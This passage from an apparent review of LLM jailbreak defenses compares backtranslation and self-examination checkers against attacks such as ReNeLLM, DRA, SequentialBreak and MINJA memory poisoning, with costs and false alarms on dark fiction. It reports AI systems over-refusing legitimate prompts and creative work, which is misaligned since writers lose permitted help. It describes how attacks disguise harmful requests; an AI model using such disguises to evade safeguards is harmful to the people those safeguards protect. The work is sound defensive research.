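Self-Eval was weaker partly because it intervened less often. It refused fewer safe prompts than PARDEN, Intention Analysis, Self-Reminder or paraphrasing. But that can't explain the gap between Self-Eval and SafeProbing, which refused almost as few safe prompts and let through less than a third as many attacks.

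### Seven attacks on Qwen and Mistral

Zhao and colleagues ran the larger test, disguising all 520 AdvBench requests with each attack. They targeted Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to judge the answers. For backtranslation, each target model also inferred the requests from its own draft answers.

The ReNeLLM attack rewrites a request and nests it inside a harmless-looking task. The DRA attack breaks up a harmful instruction and has the model reassemble it in its answer. AutoDAN-Turbo, mentioned earlier, collects strategies that have worked and reuses them. The table again gives attack success rates, converted from the paper's defense success rates.

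| Attack | Qwen, no defense | Qwen, back-translation | Qwen, self-examination | Mistral, no defense | Mistral, back-translation | Mistral, self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 86.0% | 5.0% | 19.4% | 88.5% | 22.3% | 5.2% |
| PAIR | 51.0% | 11.3% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 16.2% | 3.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 79.6% | 23.7% | 29.6% | 99.2% | 28.8% | 16.0% |
| DRA | 94.4% | 33.1% | 58.7% | 84.4% | 40.6% | 6.3% |
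| AutoDAN-Turbo | 73.3% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Average of all seven | 69.0% | 14.5% | 19.9% | 87.7% | 24.9% | 6.4% |

Both defenses worked much better here than Self-Eval did on Llama 3.1. ReNeLLM was still the hardest or second-hardest attack in all four combinations of model and defense. In one example, ReNeLLM turned a request for a database-hacking tutorial into a table with missing descriptions for the model to fill in. The model wrote out the attack step by step, then added a last row recommending a warning about law and ethics. A checker could mistake the finished table for security training material.

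GPT-4.1, used as a second judge, rated some of Qwen's answers for harm from 1 to 5, with similar results. For ReNeLLM, the score fell from 4.74 with no defense to 2.45 with backtranslation and 2.62 with self-examination. For DRA, it fell from 4.89 to 2.47 with backtranslation and 3.42 with self-examination. So at least on Qwen, backtranslation's lead against these two attacks doesn't depend on using Llama Guard as the judge.

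None of these attacks was adapted to the defenses. Zhao and colleagues developed the PAIR prompts against Vicuna and reused them, and AutoDAN-Turbo learned its attacks on undefended models. Wang and colleagues had found that PAIR succeeded much more often when it could search against backtranslation, so the rates above probably understate how often a determined attacker could succeed.

Backtranslation was much less useful on some other models. Zhao and colleagues tested it on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, with five target models. With backtranslation, ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 91% to 20% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 85% to 22% on the newer Qwen3-8B. On GLM-4-9B it fell only from 72% to 57%, and on Llama-3.1-8B from 56% to 47%.

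The Llama result is surprising because backtranslation relies on refusals, and without a defense Llama resisted ReNeLLM better than the other four models did. The requests Llama inferred may have been too innocent, or they may have failed the fit test, in which case the defense releases the draft. Either explanation would also account for Llama having the fewest false alarms of the five models on XSTest.

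### What the checker can recognize

These differences seem to depend on what the answer contains and which model reads it. When an attack produces an ordinary set of instructions, either method has a good chance of catching it. For example, AutoDAN's long persona affects the prompt much more than the answer, and backtranslation cut the attack's success rate on Qwen from 86.0% to 5.0%.

The answer to a nested story can keep much more of the disguise. In DeepInception's stories, the useful details may be spread over dialogue in which each line looks harmless. With TAP, a vague or academic-sounding answer can be enough. The judge in the test by Mia and colleagues had to decide whether an answer helped with a particular harmful request, whereas a checker that reads only the answer, as in *LLM Self Defense*, has to detect the harm without a particular request to check against.

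The checker's judgment matters just as much. AutoDAN allows the clearest comparison because both papers tested it. Self-examination stopped 42% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Llama 3.1, 77% on Qwen and 94% on Mistral. The judges, and possibly the prompts, differed between the papers, so only the Qwen and Mistral figures are directly comparable.

Mistral surprisingly did better than Qwen, despite having weaker safety training. This may be partly because Mistral flags more of everything. On ordinary instructions, self-examination reduced the average rating of Mistral's answers by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, twice the drop for Qwen. But 58.7% of DRA attacks got past Qwen and 6.3% got past Mistral, a gap that seems too large for this to fully explain. Mistral's answers may also have been more explicit.

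Luo and Han provide a cleaner test of whether the harm shows in the prompt or in the answer. They used WildGuard, a model trained to classify harmful text, on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the answer. They didn't test backtranslation or self-examination. The two attacks were ReNeLLM and SequentialBreak, which hides a harmful request among harmless ones in a list of questions or a game.

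The attacker had up to 36 tries per request with SequentialBreak and up to 80 with ReNeLLM, and the attack counted as successful if any try worked. Each cell gives the attack success rate on Vicuna, then on GPT-3.5.

| What WildGuard read | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defense) | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| The prompt | 23% / 26% | 60% / 72% |
| The prompt and the answer | 65% / 60% | 38% / 35% |

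Showing the checker the model's answer helped against ReNeLLM but hurt against SequentialBreak. ReNeLLM writes a new disguise for each request, so the prompt can look harmless, but a useful answer has to include the harmful steps. SequentialBreak uses fixed templates that a prompt checker may learn to recognize, and the answers it produces surround the harmful part with harmless text. A long story with one dangerous passage could make the harm harder to detect in the same way.

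Combining both kinds of checker works better than relying on either one. Luo and Han used two prompt checkers followed by two models that read both the prompt and the answer. With only the prompt checkers, ReNeLLM succeeded on 48% of requests to Vicuna and 50% of requests to GPT-3.5. Adding the answer checkers cut both rates to 4%. But they made little difference against SequentialBreak, which succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna and 21% to GPT-3.5 without them, and 20% and 16% with them.

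### Newer and larger models

Fixed personas have lost more of their effectiveness than nested tasks have. In tests by Luo and Han, three well-known personas almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. SequentialBreak succeeded for 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, while ReNeLLM succeeded for 87% and 12%, respectively. These rates are partly due to the many tries per request. A single round of SequentialBreak's three templates worked 82% of the time on GPT-4o and 16% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.

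Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, found a similar split among open models. Their own defense adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes, and they didn't compare it with any answer checkers, but they also tested attacks on undefended models. The AIM persona ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") worked on every request to Gemma 3 4B, 1% of requests to Qwen3-32B, and none to Qwen3.5-9B. ReNeLLM still succeeded on 70% of requests to Qwen3-32B and 31% to Qwen3.5-9B. A defense that stops only stock personas would therefore add little protection to the two Qwen models.

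Their results also show the risk of comparing numbers across papers. Without a defense, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to all the cipher attacks that Dang and colleagues tried, but to only 40% in the test by Mia and colleagues. GCG succeeded 40% of the time in one test and never in the other. The two groups used different judges and may have built the attacks differently.

Answer checking can still be useful on recent commercial models, at least the smaller ones. ReNeLLM succeeded on 52% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini without added defenses. Combining two prompt checkers with two answer checkers reduced the success rates of five attacks by an average of 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luo and Han had turned off reasoning, the working-out a model can do before it answers, so these results may not hold with reasoning on.

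They also made trial runs on the most advanced commercial models, but so few attacks succeeded that there was little for a defense to improve. Other attacks sometimes succeed on such models, as Franco found with TAP. But at a success rate of 5%, a test with 50 requests would produce two or three harmful answers, too few to tell whether a checker helps.

Most of the evidence on backtranslation and self-examination comes from small open models, and those in the two reruns had between 4 and 9 billion parameters. A larger model should be better at detecting harm in a story, but it is also harder to attack successfully. The attacks that still succeed may produce the answers whose harm it is least able to detect.

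### When the answer is only the last step

An agent can do harm before it writes an answer. To measure this, Mia and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that require tools. Llama-3.1-8B again wrote the final answers.

The tests used three attacks. AgenticRed automatically evolves jailbreak prompts. MINJA uses ordinary-looking queries to plant harmful entries in the agent's memory, where the agent may retrieve them during a later task. TRACE splits a harmful goal into smaller tasks and revises its approach based on feedback. The table shows the results without a defense, then with Self-Eval.

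| Attack | Harmful final answers | Harm at an earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 25.00% → 0% | Unsafe plans: 35.14% → 26.09% |
| MINJA | 17.31% → 0% | Unsafe memory entries: 93.18% → 95.65% |
| TRACE | 11.54% → 0% | Unsafe plans: 91.49% → 93.62% |

Self-Eval stopped every harmful final answer, a much better result than it had against the nine attacks on AdvBench requests. The percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, so without the defense the three attacks produced about 28 harmful answers in total, and Self-Eval is unlikely to have caught them all by luck. MINJA and TRACE work through memory and planning, and their final answers may have stated the harm more openly than a nested story does. Self-Eval may also have blocked nearly everything in this setting, including harmless answers, and results on harmful tasks alone can't rule that out.

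The plans and memory entries were about as unsafe as before. A check on the final answer comes too late to change them, and it can't undo a tool call. Under TRACE, the agent made 67 tool calls with Self-Eval and 74 without it. A planted memory entry is especially troublesome because it remains after the conversation is blocked. With MINJA, the agent retrieved poisoned entries in every test condition, including with Self-Eval.

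Under TRACE, the share of unsafe plans rose from 26.00% to 91.49%. Its success rate was 11.54%, slightly lower than the 13.46% for the same tasks with no attack, so anyone who read only the final answers would think it had failed.

Blocking the answer prevents the harm when a chatbot only writes stories, because the text is all the user gets. An agent also needs checks before it acts. Progent, one of the defenses that Mia and colleagues survey, compares each tool call with a list of permitted tools and arguments before the call runs. It doesn't block harmful text, so an agent that also writes text for users would still need a check on its answers.

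## What the extra pass costs

A service that checks its answers has to check the harmless ones too, and these usually make up most of its traffic. The extra computation depends mainly on how much new text the check generates, and backtranslation generates far more than self-examination.

### Counting tokens

Suppose a model takes time *r* to read a token and *w* to write one, and let |*S*| be the number of tokens in the prompt *S*. Without a defense, writing the draft *O* takes

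*T₀ = r|S| + w|O|*

If the draft isn't a refusal, backtranslation adds the inferred request *S′*, the fit test on the draft's first 150 tokens, and the start of a second answer:

*T₀ + (r|O| + w|S′|) + r(|S′| + 150) + (r|S′| + wk)*

Here *k* is the number of tokens the target model writes in the second answer before the defense stops it. Self-examination adds only the time to read the draft and a question, *Q*, and to write a verdict of *v* tokens:

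*T₀ + r(|O| + |Q|) + wv*

Both formulas leave out backtranslation's fixed instructions and assume that one model performs every step. A smaller second model would have a lower *r* and *w*.

A model reads much faster than it writes. It can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it has to write one token at a time because each depends on those before it. *ADTGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety monitor that runs while a model writes, also reports timings for the model without the monitor. The first token of the answer appeared after 25 milliseconds with a 128-token prompt and after 203 milliseconds with a 2,048-token prompt, so each extra token took about 0.09 milliseconds to read. Each token took about 19 milliseconds to write, roughly 200 times as long.

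At those speeds, a 300-token draft takes 5.7 seconds to write. Reading it back and writing a one-word verdict adds about 0.05 seconds, or 1%. Backtranslation with a 15-token inferred request and a full second answer adds 6 seconds, which doubles the total. If the second answer stops after 20 tokens, the extra time falls to 0.7 seconds, or about 12%.

Developers who pay for a model by the token see a similar pattern in their bills. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang and colleagues found that self-examination gives the model more tokens to read but hardly any more to write, and that delay and energy use rise with the number of tokens written. The extra reading still adds to the bill, and Llama Guard's long instructions made it one of the more expensive defenses they compared.

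### Timings on a single GPU

Wang and colleagues timed their defenses with Vicuna-13B on one A6000, a workstation graphics card, with answers limited to 300 tokens. The table gives the average seconds per prompt, with the ratio to the undefended model in parentheses.

| Defense | Harmless prompts (MT-Bench) | GCG attacks | Defense success rate on GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.56 | 53.84 | 8% |
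| Backtranslation | 86.91 (2.1) | 78.22 (1.5) | 98% |
| Backtranslation, second answer stopped after 20 tokens | 49.86 (1.2) | 61.70 (1.1) | 96% |
| Response check | 65.84 (1.6) | 82.37 (1.5) | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 45.42 (1.1) | 31.69 (0.6) | 84% |
| SmoothLLM | 128.12 (3.1) | 88.17 (1.6) | 92% |

Backtranslation took about as long on harmless prompts as the formula predicts. It added 45 seconds to a harmless prompt but only 24 to an attack, probably because the second answer to an attack is usually a short refusal.

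Stopping the second answer early cut the extra time on harmless prompts from 45 seconds to 8. The defense success rate fell by two percentage points, or one attack out of 50. Early stopping works if the target model refuses in its opening words, as Vicuna usually does. It could miss a refusal that comes after a polite introduction, and the phrase list can no longer catch the word "illegal" near the end of a second answer. Missing these late matches could also prevent some false alarms, but Wang and colleagues didn't report answer quality for this version. If the target model reasons before it answers, the first 20 tokens might contain only reasoning, so the defense would have to wait longer for a refusal.

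Response check, a version of self-examination, was much slower than the formula predicts. Vicuna only had to read a short draft and write a rating, yet the check added 24 seconds to the time taken to answer a harmless prompt. Vicuna may have gone on to explain its ratings. If so, limiting the rating to a few tokens would remove most of the delay.

Attacks took less time to process with paraphrasing than with no defense, most likely because Vicuna refused more of them and refusals are short. A low average time on attacks therefore doesn't show that a defense takes little compute. Even on harmless prompts, adding an example refusal to the prompt shortened Vicuna's answers, which lowered the average time to 37.83 seconds.

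### Newer measurements, and a puzzle

Mia and colleagues timed the defenses in their agent on XSTest prompts. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B, whole run | Llama-3.1-8B, final answer only | Qwen3.5-4B, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.64 | 4.28 | 72.44 |
| Self-Eval | 14.40 | 5.15 | 73.33 |
| SafeProbing | 15.50 | 6.47 | 140.68 |
| Intention Analysis | 15.74 | 6.42 | 164.92 |
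| PARDEN | 123.30 | 113.99 | 91.88 |

With Llama, Self-Eval lengthened the whole run by 6%. That run includes the more than 8 seconds the agent spent choosing tools, whichever defense it used. The final answer alone took 20% longer, which is a better estimate for a chatbot without tools, though the increase here was less than a second.

PARDEN's result is hard to explain from its design. The model has to repeat only about 60 tokens, and Llama wrote its entire undefended answer in about 4 seconds, so the repetition shouldn't take 110 seconds. Something in the implementation probably caused the delay. The recorded token counts don't explain it, since they are about 300 per prompt whether the model uses no defense, Self-Eval or PARDEN. These counts may leave out the tokens that the defenses use.

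Self-Eval was much slower when the agent was under attack. These are average times in seconds, with Erase-and-Check for comparison:

| Attack | No defense | Self-Eval | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 338 | 573 | 378 |
| MINJA | 33 | 104 | 37 |
| TRACE | 122 | 503 | 130 |

One possible reason is that some attacks stop as soon as they succeed. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), which introduces a defense for reasoning models, notes that a weak defense can look fast because the attacker finishes early. The paper therefore reports times only for attacks that the defense stopped. Self-Eval blocked every harmful final answer in these runs, so the attacks may have continued until they ran out of attempts.

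That can't be the whole explanation, because TRACE succeeded only 11.54% of the time without a defense, so few runs would have ended early. Erase-and-Check reduced TRACE's success rate to 1.92% and added just 8 seconds. Self-Eval also didn't lead to more tool calls under TRACE.

The more likely cause is the way Self-Eval ran inside the agent. It may have checked many intermediate texts instead of one final answer, read a growing history each time, or triggered a new attempt after every block. Mia and colleagues warn that a defense's overhead can recur at each step an agent takes, but they don't break these times down by stage, so all three explanations are guesses.

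### Waiting for the first word

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. A check on the full draft prevents this, because the service can't show any text until the draft is finished and checked. In the ADTGuard timings, a model with a 1,000-token prompt produced its first token after 0.1 seconds and finished a 1,024-token answer after 19.3 seconds. With a check on the full draft, the user would see nothing for 19.3 seconds even if the check were instant. Chen and colleagues considered this delay impractical and designed SENTINEL to check the answer as the model writes it.

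A service can keep most of the benefit of streaming by checking the answer in pieces. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to check an answer after each sentence. A buffer holds each sentence until it passes, and the target model writes the next one in the meantime. If a sentence takes *g* seconds to write and *c* seconds to check, and *c* is smaller than *g*, then sentence *n* reaches the user after

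*ng + c*

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, each taking 0.5 seconds to write and 0.05 seconds to check. If the system checks each sentence while writing the next, the first sentence appears after 0.55 seconds and the last after 10.05. With a single 0.05-second check at the end, the whole answer appears after 10.05 seconds.

The drawback is that the service releases the early sentences before the rest of the answer can be checked. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but the purpose of a story can take much longer to become clear. Checking repeatedly also creates more chances for a false alarm. SentGuard flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. In one of the five test sets, it flagged 7.92% of safe answers, while GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this task, flagged 24.55%.

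Backtranslation is harder to run on a draft piece by piece. Each piece would need a new inferred request and a new answer to that request, and the opening of a story would often suggest only a harmless request for a story.

Some monitors check every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes one that scores each token while the target model writes the next, so it causes a delay only if it is slower than the model. It takes about 22.6 milliseconds per token. That would slow a model as fast as the one in the ADTGuard tests, which needed only 19 milliseconds per token, although the hardware may differ. ADTGuard's own monitor added about 12% to the total time and increased the time to the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds.

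A check that reads only the prompt can run while the target model writes its answer. DoubtProbe works this way, and it made responses only 5% slower in tests by Yin and colleagues. However, it makes several calls to a model with 72 billion parameters, so it uses more computing power than the delay suggests. Yin and colleagues measured a 50% delay for Llama Guard 4, but they ran it through an outside service and DoubtProbe on their own server, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Their timings cover only five harmless and five harmful prompts.

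### Cheaper checks and what they can miss

#### A smaller second model

A smaller inferring model saves little time if the target model writes a full second answer, because that answer accounts for almost all the extra time. With early stopping, the inferring model accounts for a little under half of the extra time in the earlier example, so a smaller one is more worthwhile. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the choice of inferring model made little difference to protection or to the quality of ordinary answers, which averaged between 6.16 and 6.42 out of 10.

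Other defenses are more sensitive to this choice. Capability-Routed Guard also relies on a second model, called the extractor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, one attack succeeded 9.0% of the time and the false positive rate on XSTest was 3.2%. With the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, both figures were 12.0%.

For self-examination, training can make up for a smaller model size. On complete answers, SentGuard had an average F1 score of 88.7, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.5. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of flags that were correct. One of the five test sets came from SentGuard's developers, but SentGuard still led by 86.2 to 83.7 without it.

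#### A shorter verdict

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a checker that writes a single token, either allow or block. Its instructions never change, so the server caches them and processes only the new text. The median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds on one accelerator, not counting network delays. A checker limited to one token can't reason in writing, which could matter when a story obscures a passage's purpose.

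The timings also assume a limit of 4,096 tokens, which long fiction can exceed. HaloGuard 2.0 has a similar problem. Its developers trained it on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and for longer answers it scores one window at the start and another at the end. The middle of an answer longer than about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, would go unchecked.

#### Periodic checks

SENTINEL limits the added time by checking at most ten times, all within the first 100 tokens. A check took 0.17 seconds on average with short GCG prompts and 0.43 seconds with AutoDAN's long ones. SENTINEL often stops attacks after the first few checks, but a harmless answer of normal length goes through all ten, which would take about 1.7 seconds with a short prompt. Chen and colleagues estimate the overhead at under 10% for an answer of 1,024 tokens, and the percentage would be higher for a shorter answer.

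Spreading the same ten checks over a longer answer would take about the same amount of computation and could catch instructions that appear late in a story. But the user would see more text between checks unless the service held it back.

#### Checking only suspicious conversations

A service can also run a cheap filter on every conversation and save the expensive check for those it flags. If the filter costs *f*, the full check costs *C*, and the filter flags a share *p* of conversations, the average extra cost is

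*f + pC*

For example, if the filter adds 1% to the response time and flags 5% of conversations for a full check that doubles the response time, the average increase is only 6%.

The full check can't stop an attack that the filter doesn't flag. If the filter flags 80% of otherwise successful attacks and the full check stops 94% of those, together they stop about 75%. A filter that reads only the prompt may miss a harmful request wrapped in a story, as WildGuard often missed ReNeLLM's disguises in Luo and Han's tests. A quick self-examination of the draft may be a better filter for deciding when to run backtranslation, because reading the draft takes little computing power. The service would still have to hold back the whole draft, so it would save computing power but couldn't stream the answer.

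## False alarms on dark but legitimate fiction

Both defenses set the user's story aside because it may be a disguise. In doing so, they also ignore the best evidence that a novelist's request is acceptable. Someone who wants to write a poisoning scene and someone who wants to poison a relative may use many of the same words, and it takes the characters, the genre and the surrounding chapters to tell them apart.

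Some of that evidence survives in the draft, because a scene is still recognizable as fiction. Whether it helps depends on what the defense checks the draft for.

### A murder scene without a method

Suppose a crime novelist asks for a scene in which Ruth, a church organist, kills her brother-in-law. In the model's draft, they sit at a kitchen table. Ruth stirs his tea, asks about his drive and listens to the clock until he stops talking. The draft doesn't name the poison, the dose or where she got it, so a would-be poisoner would learn nothing from it.

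With backtranslation, the scene first has to get past the phrase list, which will stop it if Ruth whispers "I'm sorry" over the body. If she doesn't, the inferring model reads the scene without the novelist's prompt. At least three requests could lie behind it:

- Write a scene in which a woman poisons her brother-in-law.
- Describe what happens when someone drinks poisoned tea.
- Explain how to poison a relative without raising suspicion.

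The target model would probably answer the first request and might answer the second. The instruction to give the most harmful possibility favors the third. A safety-trained model should refuse that one, and the novelist would then get the stock refusal. A careful inferring model could rule out the third request because the scene contains no explanation. But the instruction makes this less likely, and in the heist example the inferring model left out the criminal mastermind entirely.

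Self-examination could raise a false alarm more directly, because the checker was originally asked whether the text contains "harmful content", which can mean content about harm or content that does harm. Ruth's scene is only the first kind. A checker that used the first meaning would block most crime novels.

In a different version of the scene, Ruth's sister asks how she did it, and Ruth tells her what she used, where she bought it, how much she needed and how she hid the taste. If the details are right, the draft works as a set of instructions even though they appear in dialogue, so both defenses should block it. "Explain how to poison a relative", which was a bad guess about the first scene, is an accurate description of this one. The novelist loses little, because readers can follow the plot without knowing the dose.

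A check should therefore distinguish text that depicts harm from text that enables it, although a few texts enable harm without teaching anything. *CourtGuard* (2026) introduces a method for judging text against a written policy and uses it to audit labels in existing safety datasets. The original annotators had marked one response, a realistic bomb threat in the perpetrator's voice, as safe, but the method marked it unsafe because the policy forbids generating threats. A thriller might well need such a note, but anyone could also send it as a real threat.

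### What the over-refusal tests measured

No published work appears to have tested backtranslation or self-examination on dark fiction. The nearest evidence comes from XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous or offensive. A defended model refused to answer one of them, "Why should black beans never be president?", on the grounds that it involved racial discrimination.

Very little of XSTest concerns fiction. Only one of its ten types of safe prompt, each with 25 prompts, is about fictional characters, and it asks for their private details. A few other prompts are set in video games. All of these are short questions, and none asks for anything like Ruth's scene. MT-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used to measure how backtranslation affects ordinary answers, has 80 prompts. At most 20 could count as fiction, ten for writing and ten for role-play, and some of the writing prompts ask for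 emails or blog posts. The MT-Bench scores suggested a false alarm rate of about 8% for Vicuna, but the rate could easily be higher for crime novels.

#### Self-Exam on six models

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang and colleagues tested the method from *LLM Self Defense*, which they call Self-Exam, on the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. The table shows the share of safe prompts each model refused outright and the share of unsafe prompts it accepted.

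| Model | Safe refused, no defense | Safe refused, Self-Exam | Unsafe accepted, no defense | Unsafe accepted, Self-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 19.2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.0% | 21.6% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 16.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.8% | 10.0% | 31.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% | 25.6% |

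The paper reports 200 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, but these numbers seem to be swapped. Mia and colleagues list 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in the same benchmark. The percentages also fit 250 safe prompts, since 0.4% is one prompt in 250 but not a whole number of prompts out of 200. If there were 250 safe prompts, Llama's refusals of them rose from 12 to 48, Qwen's from 20 to 54 and Mistral's from 1 to 12.

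These false alarms came with very little gain in safety. On Llama, Self-Exam added 36 refusals of safe prompts, while the number of unsafe prompts accepted stayed at 15. Flagging answers at random, at the rate Self-Exam flagged answers to safe prompts, would have caught about two of those 15. On Qwen, random flagging would have caught about four of 30, and Self-Exam caught two. Self-Exam did better on Phi and Mistral, where it was about twice as likely to flag answers to unsafe prompts as answers to safe ones. A difference of one or two prompts could be chance, but on Llama and Qwen the checker seems to have reacted to how the text sounded.

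These cases were hard for Self-Exam. The unsafe prompts weren't disguised, so the checker was left with answers to openly unsafe requests that the model had not refused. The checker has a better chance of catching a harmful answer when a jailbreak has tricked the model into writing something it would normally flag.

The safety classifier Llama Guard did about as well on the unsafe prompts, with far fewer false alarms. It raised refusals of safe prompts only from 8.0% to 8.4% on Qwen and from 0.4% to 0.8% on Mistral. So checking the answer doesn't have to cause many false alarms, at least on XSTest. But Llama Guard may have caused them on other tests. With it, Llama's accuracy fell from 31% to 9% on a set of law questions, though it didn't change on grade-school math.

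Self-Exam had almost no effect on either of those tests. On ordinary user requests, it raised Llama's refusal rate from 1.6% to 5.1%, a much smaller increase than on XSTest. Its false alarms were concentrated on requests that sound dangerous, as requests for dark fiction usually do.

#### A conflicting result

Mia and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. The table shows their over-refusal rates on the same 250 safe prompts, counting both full and partial refusals.

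| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Self-Eval | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| SafeProbing | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| PARDEN | 17.6% | 50.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 32.4% | 23.2% |

Llama refused 13 safe prompts with Self-Eval and 20 without it, even though a check that only turns answers into refusals can't reduce the number of refusals. It also gave harmful answers to slightly more of the unsafe prompts with Self-Eval, 3.52% compared with 2.51%. Llama may have answered differently from one run to the next, or this version of Self-Eval may let the model try again when it objects to a draft.

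The choice of model can't explain the conflict, because both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B. The definition of a refusal can't explain it either. Mia and colleagues included partial refusals, which should have made their rates higher. (Zhang and colleagues also report partial refusals, but those figures seem to include full refusals for some models and not for others.)

The studies also used different models to classify the answers, GPT-4o-mini for Zhang and colleagues and GPT-5-mini for Mia and colleagues. Mia and colleagues ran their defenses inside an agent with tools, so the drafts may have drawn on search results and read more like reference material. The most likely cause is the checker's instructions, since just moving the question made a large difference in the tests by Phute and colleagues. Self-Eval also let through about half of the jailbreaks that worked without it, which would fit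 a lenient checker. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Self-Exam on jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether its strictness would have stopped more of them.

The two papers also disagree about Intention Analysis. On Llama, Zhang and colleagues found that it refused fewer safe prompts than Self-Exam (14.0% versus 19.2%), whereas Mia and colleagues found that it refused six times as many as Self-Eval. A developer can't rank these defenses from published over-refusal rates and would have to test the exact version they plan to use.

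PARDEN's 50% on Qwen probably comes from the same setup fault that seems to have added harmful answers on this model. The judge's relevance score for the answers also fell, from 95.50% to 14.86%. On Llama, the response quality score fell from 67.88% to 23.40%, much more than a 17.6% refusal rate could cause. This could happen if the system showed users the model's short copy of the answer instead of the original.

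#### Disputed labels

Some recorded false alarms may be labeling mistakes in the benchmark. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, reports that a notable portion of its false positives were prompts that arguably deserved a flag, including questions about lethal methods, covert poisoning and planned theft. A classifier's developers have a reason to see its errors this way, but the labels are debatable. A question about covert poisoning might come from a poisoner or from Ruth's author, and the prompt alone may not show which. For dark fiction, testers would need to agree in advance on how much detail makes a scene usable.

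### What happens to writers

People often ask chatbots for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found requests for fiction in 34% of 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It counted anything "not grounded in real-world facts" as fiction, so the share of requests for novels and short stories is presumably smaller.

A low overall false positive rate can hide frequent refusals for people writing dark fiction, such as crime and horror. Suppose a service handles a million legitimate conversations, 34% of them involve fiction, and a tenth of that fiction is dark. If a checker blocks 20% of the dark fiction conversations and nothing else, it blocks 6,800 conversations, and its overall false positive rate is under 0.7%.

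The clearest recent reports of refused creative work involve other safeguards. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested AI tools on design tasks for interactive stories. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts, two of them for puzzles, and labeled them "violative cyber content", with the same label when the researchers tried again. The researchers attribute all five refusals to the companies' own safety filters, and nothing suggests that backtranslation or self-examination was involved.

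Some refused requests succeeded on a second attempt, and others only after the researchers stated that the content was fictional. This suggests that context can help a legitimate request succeed, although an attacker can also claim that the content is fictional.

In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5, which acted as the judge, also refused to rate two results from a puzzle task that another model had completed. The same problem could affect self-examination. If the checker refuses to give a verdict, the service must either treat the draft as harmful, which adds a false alarm if the draft is legitimate, or treat it as harmless and risk releasing a harmful draft.

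Other models objected for a reason unrelated to safety. When Koenitz and colleagues asked them to fill in the gaps in a partly specified game, some objected to making up facts about an unfamiliar game. Telling them to act as a narrative designer resolved the objection. A count of refused creative prompts could easily include such cases, so it's worth reading the refusals before attributing them to a safety filter.

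There is less evidence about how writers react. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, studied 22 creative writers using a chatbot that refused innocuous requests, such as one for a story outline. The refusals came from the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o, not from a safety filter. The researchers wanted to know whether a refusal could make writers think about how much they relied on AI. Reactions varied with the stage of writing, the writer's beliefs about good writing and the role the writer wanted the AI to play.

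In a preliminary study with eight writers, one told Qin and colleagues, "If I'm refused, I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable." Backtranslation's stock refusal gives no reason, so Ruth's author wouldn't know whether to change the poison, the dialogue or the whole chapter. Some of the writers also thought a refusal would be gentler if the chatbot first asked why they wanted the text. But a writer's answer would help a safety check only if the system could tell whether it was honest.

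In earlier studies that Qin and colleagues reviewed, some writers felt that refusals of forbidden content limited what they could explore. Others found that the refusals prompted a closer look at the text.

### Most blocked requests would be legitimate

Even an accurate check will block mostly legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the defense catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of blocked requests that are actually harmful is

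*dh / (dh + f(1 − h))*

Suppose one in 1,000 requests is a disguised harmful one, and the defense blocks 98% of these and 5% of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 98 of the 5,093 blocked requests, about 2%, would be harmful.

Catching every harmful request would barely change this. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a defense has a rate that low, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 legitimate cases without a single false alarm. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, and MT-Bench has 80.

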